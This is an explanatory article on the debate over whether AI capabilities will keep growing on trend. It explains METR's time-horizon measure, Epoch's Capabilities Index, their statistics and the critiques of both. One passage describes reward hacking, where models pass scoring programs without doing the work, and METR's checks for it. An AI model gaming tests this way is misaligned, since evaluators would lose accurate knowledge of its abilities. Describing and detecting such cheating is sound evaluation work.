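# The case that AI progress will continue on trend, and how it is put to sceptics

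## What "on trend" means, and who argues about it

People who argue that AI progress will continue on trend expect the abilities of AI models, which have risen fast and fairly regularly for several years, to keep rising at about the same rate for some years more. Some expect a faster rate. Advocates of this view include forecasters, academic researchers, staff at organisations that test AI models and heads of the companies that build them. They draw large conclusions from it about jobs, scientific discovery and whether anyone should deliberately slow AI development. Many critics accept the record of the past few years but dispute what it measures, what caused it, or how far anyone can extrapolate from it.

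### Doubling times and other vocabulary

Much of the dispute concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If a quantity starts at N and its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is d, then after time t it is N × 2^(t/d). For example, an imaginary AI system can handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that task length doubles every four months. For a second imaginary system, the task length grows by a fixed seven hours a year.

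| Time | Doubles every four months | Gains seven hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 22 hours |

The two are level at the start and after one year, so someone who checked only at those times could not tell them apart. After three years, one is ahead by a factor of 23.

On an ordinary graph, the doubling system looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Steady doubling then makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. In this debate, "acceleration" in an exponential measure usually means that the doubling time is shrinking, so the line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

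The debate is mostly about large language models, which learn from text to write text and code and, increasingly, to take actions on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the new models. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

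Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of fragments of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards its successes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

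A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Like training, benchmarks favour work that a machine can mark. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a kind of selection bias, towards clearly defined tasks and away from messier real jobs.

### Four claims under one name

The best-known chart in the debate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It plots the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a 50% success rate. People who post the chart online often imply, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observed, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes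 a critic of his who moves just as fast: several metrics show exponential growth, and extrapolating them "suggests very short timelines", meaning an early arrival of very powerful AI. At least four claims hide in that step:

1. AI capabilities will keep improving.
2. They will keep improving at about the recent rate for some years. With a stated measure and a stated period, this is the trend claim proper.
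3. Improvement will speed up.
4. AI will reach a particular threshold, such as doing research as well as human researchers, by a particular date.

A field can improve every year and still slow down, so predicting continued improvement is a weak claim. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes one way a slowdown could happen. In 2024 and 2025 developers got better answers by letting models compute for longer before replying. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world does not have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes in ordinary use, so the gain might come only once. An early-2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, also accepted that recent growth was fast but predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's figures from November 2026 do not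 show that slowdown. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites them for a doubling time of three to four months since 2024, though an average over nearly three years could hide a recent slowdown.

A steady rate of progress is, if anything, evidence against acceleration. The case for acceleration relies heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar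 metric, according to Mother Jones. Both companies' models were improving quickly, which is enough to support the trend claim.

The usual reason to expect acceleration is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as AI accelerating the development of future AI systems. But progress can also speed up because companies spend more. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or higher spending, and doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question. The answer matters for any forecast because spending can stop growing.

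Predicting when AI will reach a threshold requires still more assumptions. If models now manage 16-hour tasks and human-level research means managing 160-hour tasks, roughly a working month, then a doubling time of four months puts the date about 13 months off. If the bar is 2,000 hours, a working year, and the doubling time is seven months, the date is about four years off. This arithmetic gives extrapolators some reassurance, because at the faster rate even a tenfold error about the bar moves the date by only 13 months. But it assumes that some task length corresponds to human-level research. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on models' research abilities. According to Newsroom America, one of METR's tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of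 the results useful. Models may or may not gain that skill as they manage longer software tasks with checkable results.

The claims on the list also don't depend on one another in strict order. AI can reach a threshold without any acceleration in progress. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that at the current steady rate AI will become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, whether or not its progress ever becomes explosive.

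### Measure, start date and period

"AI is on trend" means nothing until the speaker says which measure, since when, and for how long.

Progress across the same models can look like a straight line or a steep curve, depending on the measure. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. On ordinary axes, the ECI rises in a roughly straight line while the time horizon curves upwards. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. He points out that if hours of task length were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. His argument leaves the ranking of models mostly unchanged,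 but it weakens any unqualified claim that AI is "improving exponentially", including the one Hanania's critic made about the ECI.

The start date can matter as much. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams's summary. Either rate could be called "the trend", but over the next two years the slower one would multiply task length by about 11 and the faster one by between 64 and 256. A slow baseline also makes later growth look fast, and METR itself warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, and that someone who looked only at public models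 could argue for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate.

The period matters because a four-month doubling time implies an eightfold rise over one year and a billionfold rise over ten. Someone can find the first plausible without accepting the second. A usable trend claim, which anyone could later check, would be, for example, that the 50% time horizon of publicly released models has doubled every three to four months since 2024 and will keep doing so until the end of 2027.

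### Where the argument comes from

People in computing have long predicted a technology's future by extending its past trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and projected that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Chips kept improving for decades, though not at the rate he had first projected. Ray Kurzweil, especially in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), extended the idea far beyond chips. He plotted calculations per second per dollar back to the mechanical calculators of 1900, argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, and predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029. Noahpinion traces the separate idea of runaway progress to the mathematician I. J. Good, who envisioned an "intelligence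 explosion", and to the novelist Vernor Vinge.

None of this explained why more computing should make machines cleverer. Richard Sutton's short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argued from history that general methods that exploit growing computation had eventually beaten systems built on researchers' own knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, then fitted scaling laws to measurements of language models. These formulas relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and compute, but they don't predict which skills come with a lower error.

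Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made all four claims in "Situational Awareness" (2024). He added up the yearly growth in compute, the gains from better algorithms, and the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools, and projected another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could then do the work of an AI researcher, and he expected automated research to speed up AI progress after that. A reader can accept the essay's early chapters without accepting the later ones.

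### The camps of 2026

Trend extrapolators treat the record as the best guide and put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a change in the trend. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asks such people for their model of what drives the trend, and argues that anyone without a model should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, blames repeated underestimates of AI on "exponential blindness". Naam accepts the contrast but sides with the empiricists, writing that forecasters should become "AI empiricists" now that companies have released data on real work.

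A second camp expects acceleration, and its warnings grew much louder in November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Mother Jones, which collected this and similar remarks, added that most people even in this community still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and doubted that training on verifiable outcomes was a route to human-like learning. Within a year he was arguing, in a passage Noahpinion quotes, that AI would soon master AI research because its results can be checked, as they can in mathematics.

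Others expect the inputs to run short, because recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, so ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. People who hold this view can accept that AI helps with research and still expect the extra effort only to maintain the current pace of progress.

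Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models are the wrong design, and he left to build "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He calculates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. But the comparison counts raw bytes and applies to training on text alone, whereas developers now also use images and reinforcement learning. When an Anthropic mathematician announced in November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence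 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). His reply is a fair point about how uneven these systems are, but it gives no reason to expect the measured trends to stop.

The last camp accepts the test results but expects AI to change the world slowly. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says that those who predicted fast improvement were clearly right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Williams counts himself and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, but concedes that their best arguments apply only to the speed and scale of what is coming, and that their opponents may well be right about the direction.

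## How the length of tasks AI can complete is measured

METR's time horizon expresses AI test results as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. To calculate it, METR chooses tasks, times people on them, runs AI models on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time for each model, and reads a horizon off the curve. It then draws a line through the horizons of successive models. Critics have questioned nearly every step. Some of the possible errors would make every horizon too long or too short without affecting the estimated growth rate, while others would change that rate.

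### Tasks, people and runs

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues built METR's first suite from two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives looking up a fact on Google as an example of a four-minute task. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blogger's summary of the 2025 paper, includes an eight-hour example, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor.

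For METR, a long task has to be one coherent piece of work, something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that hosts the chart, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each.

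METR pays professionals in the relevant fields to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Around four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's figure for 29% of the tasks because it could not get a valid timing, for instance when too few people succeeded.

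To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages how it uses them. METR tunes this set-up on a small batch of practice tasks, then runs six independent attempts at each task in a larger set. Reviewers check the results for cheating. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and the calculation does not include how long the AI took.

### From success rates to a horizon

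For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α sets how capable the model is, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length lowers this logarithm by β. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

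For example, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or about 3.4 doublings, so the slope β is 1.39 divided by 3.4, roughly 0.41. At that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed on 60% of tasks that take a person about 2 hours 25 minutes, 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, and 40% at about 9 hours 40 minutes.

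Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model improved on long tasks. New successes on long tasks make the curve flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the model got no worse at them. The Decoder noticed that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models and concluded that it "mainly shines on longer tasks", but part of that pattern may come from the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The 50% horizon is safer to use because it sits in the middle of the curve, where the data constrain it best.

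Finally, METR takes the logarithm of each horizon and fits a straight line against the models' release dates, using models that led the field when they came out. The slope gives the number of doublings per year, and its reciprocal gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the earlier steps don't force the growth to look exponential.

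### The series since March 2025

The seven-month doubling time since 2019 comes from Kwa and colleagues, who added that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR replaced the first version of the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed or removed some that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. METR also re-estimated 14 models. Five of them show how much the figures moved (50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets):

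| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs many times and recalculating the horizon each time. The intervals are wide, but the horizon grew about ninetyfold across the table, and no plausible error in a single model's estimate could produce a rise that large.

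The revision lowered GPT-4 and raised the newest models, which made the line steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row barely changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR rounds 196 days to seven months. If task length doubles every seven months exactly, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year.

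In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At the January rate, horizons doubled seven or eight times between the start of 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time by only about 4%.

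Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next large revision on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The growth rate is second-hand too: it is the three to four months per doubling that Williams cites. At 3.6 months, near the middle of that range, task length grows by 2^(12/3.6), or about ten times, in a year. (Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the headline figure in the 2025 paper was seven months.)

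Williams's range is slightly above the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR reported in January. METR's change of tasks that month had by itself cut its figure for the period since 2024 by almost a fifth, so it would be rash to conclude from the difference that progress slowed during 2026.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. By early 2026 the best models were failing too few tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time and four reliably.

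Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is the difference between two models released 13 months apart if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took it as a sign of acceleration. Lee thinks nobody could tell whether that acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

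METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Some analysts now leave out models above that limit. The economists' paper *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits its trend line only to models with horizons of 16 hours or less, a rule it says it takes from its source. The rule excludes unreliable measurements, but the line then can't show whether the pace has changed among the strongest models.

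A noisy last point has a limited effect on a trend that runs over several years. For models since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, so even the upper end is shorter than the seven months in the original paper. Advocates of fast progress most like to quote the estimate of 89 days since 2024, which was given without an interval. That estimate covers the shortest period, and the models that could barely be measured have the most influence on it.

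The longer tasks introduced in November raise the limit on the task length METR can measure. Paying several skilled people to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, however, and according to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long the new tasks would take. It had already done this for most of the longest tasks in the older suite, with human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

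### How far to trust the human times

In a critique published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin accuses METR of staking its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is small, but not every bias in the human times would affect the growth rate. Suppose an ordinary professional would need twice as long as METR's testers for every task. Every model's horizon would then double. On a logarithmic scale, the line would move up but keep its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

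METR treats its figure for the time a human takes on each task as exact. In late November 2026 a pseudonymous forum author tested the effect of this assumption with METR's data. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts and guessed times when estimating time horizons and doubling times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

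The horizons themselves were less robust, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. If METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's average also includes only people who finished, though someone giving up after a long struggle is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

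These errors have little effect on forecasts, because at the recent pace a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which models reach a given task length by a little over four months. An error of that size matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give today's model a two-day job.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the error would grow with task length. For example, if each recorded tenfold rise in task length were really a twelvefold rise, a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be about 3.7 months. Progress would then be faster than METR's chart shows, so this bias would not support the suspicion that METR exaggerates. If METR instead gave the harder tasks to less skilled people, the measured growth would be too fast.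 METR has the data that could settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

The reanalysis needs checking, because it is a single forum post and its author says AI wrote practically all the code. However, the code is public, and the main result is to be expected from the arithmetic of logarithms.

### Task choice, cheating and the shape of the curve

The choice of tasks seems to have changed the measured growth rate more than errors in timing have. When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, a change of about 20% for a largely overlapping set of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls this a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite better, and the new doubling time lies just inside the old one's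 interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR has no independent definition of the population of tasks its suite is meant to represent, so another organisation that picked 228 reasonable software tasks could easily get a doubling time a fifth longer or shorter.

The software around the model matters less. METR changed its testing platform in the same revision and ran several models on both platforms to compare them. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on one platform and 78 on the other. On the new tasks, it was 116 and 119. All these figures lie well inside the model's confidence interval.

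Cheating is harder to quantify. A model can get a pass from the scoring program without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review each one and decide whether to change its score. Marking the run as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the work honestly, while letting it stand credits the model with a skill it did not show. Because METR has so few tasks near the top of the suite, a few such decisions could noticeably shift the estimate for a model at that level.

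Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined the curve most closely. METR's formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time they take a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, estimated from 26 AI models' results on the 228 tasks, and tested both versions by predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting. Their versions scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures.

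They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, METR's assumption held up well. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

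This damages the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without using human time, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart. The scores matched METR's points almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently measure general ability on the suite rather than minutes of human work. If so, the steady rise is real, but the labels on the vertical axis are approximate. They do not dispute the exponential growth. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot*, another critique, also argues that many other curves could replace the logistic one and still give an exponential trend.

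They warn that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with human time beyond about 30 hours, where the suite they studied ends. If difficulty levels off again there, horizons could rise sharply without much gain in ability, and if it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models kept improving. The tasks METR added in November extend into this range. Even within the old range, several growth curves fit the data equally well but give different forecasts, according to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

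### What a 12-hour horizon means

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. It does not mean that the model can be left alone for 12 hours to produce finished work. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take an agent two or three hours. Running for days without achieving anything would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

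The figure also refers to a 50% success rate, which is too low for most unattended work. If the success rate of Opus 4.6 fell with task length as it did for Opus 4.5 in the worked example, its 80% horizon would be a little over an hour and its 90% horizon about 17 minutes. At 99% the same formula gives 17 seconds, but that is not a reliable estimate because the curve is least reliable at its ends. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one that short would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could swing the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, but they start from a much lower level.

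A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR examined its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

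This limits what a user can gain by trying again. If each attempt were a coin toss, three tries would produce at least one success on 88% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on each try at the mixed third, the figure would be about 63%, and somebody would still have to recognise the good answer. But a user who learns which kinds of task a model always gets right can rely on it for those tasks much more than a 50% success rate would suggest.

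No one can convert a time horizon into a failure rate per hour. Success rates could fall on longer tasks because an agent makes random slips at a steady rate and has more chances to go wrong, or equally because it never slips but lacks some skill that long tasks more often require. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses tens of thousands of METR's runs, argues that horizon curves cannot separate such explanations but that repeated runs of the same task can.

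METR's testers are new to the project behind each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows where everything is and why earlier attempts failed, and might finish equivalent work much sooner. METR therefore says that its human times probably overstate what an expert needs in an ordinary job, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

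The number also applies to only one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found broadly similar growth in noisier data. The lengths of the horizons differed widely, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In some areas the method may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried it on video understanding, how long a task took people was a poor guide to how difficult it was for AI. Even in software, agents do worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

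The number can also lead people to underestimate what agents can do. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler, which are very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. She also no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress at the recent pace.

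## Capability indices and exhausted benchmarks

METR's time horizon comes from one collection of tasks, most of them in software. Benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge cover more subjects, but according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they usually saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A test that was hard for models in 2022 is too easy for those of 2026, and every 2022 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models. Epoch built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine these tests into one long record.

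### How the index compares models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

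A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as capability rises above or falls below that level.

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. The formula turns each score into a distance from the test's difficulty.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38%: 5 points below | not taken |
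| Model B | 82%: 15 points above | 27%: 10 points below |
| Model C | not taken | 62%: 5 points above |

B is 20 points above A on the easy test, and C is 15 points above B on the hard test. C is therefore 35 points above A, although A and C never took the same test.

The comparison between A and C depends on B's results, so a contaminated score for B would distort it. Suppose B's developer had trained it on the hard test's questions, and it would have scored 18% without that training. The hard test would then really lie 15 points above B, and C would be 40 points above A.

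In the real calculation, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They didn't know the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a computer searched for the values that best reproduced all the scores at once. Epoch AI's current version also gives each model a range of plausible values and, according to Epoch's *Methodology*, leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces progress to look steady.

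The formula gives each model only one number, yet for benchmarks with more than 40 scores it explained 81% of the variation on average. But Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer concentrates on a few skills, its models can therefore rise or fall on the index when Epoch changes the mix of tests.

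### The frontier since 2023

Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These are some of the record-setting models in a series that Epoch AI published in 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets for all but those two:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 (123.0–128.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
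| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

Epoch later gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, a score of 167.

The best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the two rates as about 8 and 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate starts in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. It puts progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for models without that training. From GPT-5 to Astra the frontier gained 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. The strongest models' scores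 have intervals of about three points either side, so this gain is compatible with the trend since 2024 and gives little support to claims of a slowdown or a second acceleration.

The size of the 2024 acceleration is much less certain than the later rate. Epoch AI took the series back to December 2021 but advises caution about values from before 2023, and the earlier rate depends heavily on them. That rate, an average of 8 points a year, combines a large rise up to GPT-4 with a gain of only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Starting the series in March 2023 would give a much bigger acceleration.

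The April 2024 date is approximate too. OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months later, and one of them, o1-mini, scored more than six points above the previous record. Two straight lines fitted around such a jump can easily meet some months before it. Epoch AI finds a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons and dates it to October 2024.

Part of the change may also come from the tests. Researchers wrote many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning around the time developers began training models for exactly those skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found a clear speed-up in several, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The index is good evidence that progress sped up on the kind of work that benchmarks contain, but weaker evidence about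 other work.

### A scale without a natural unit

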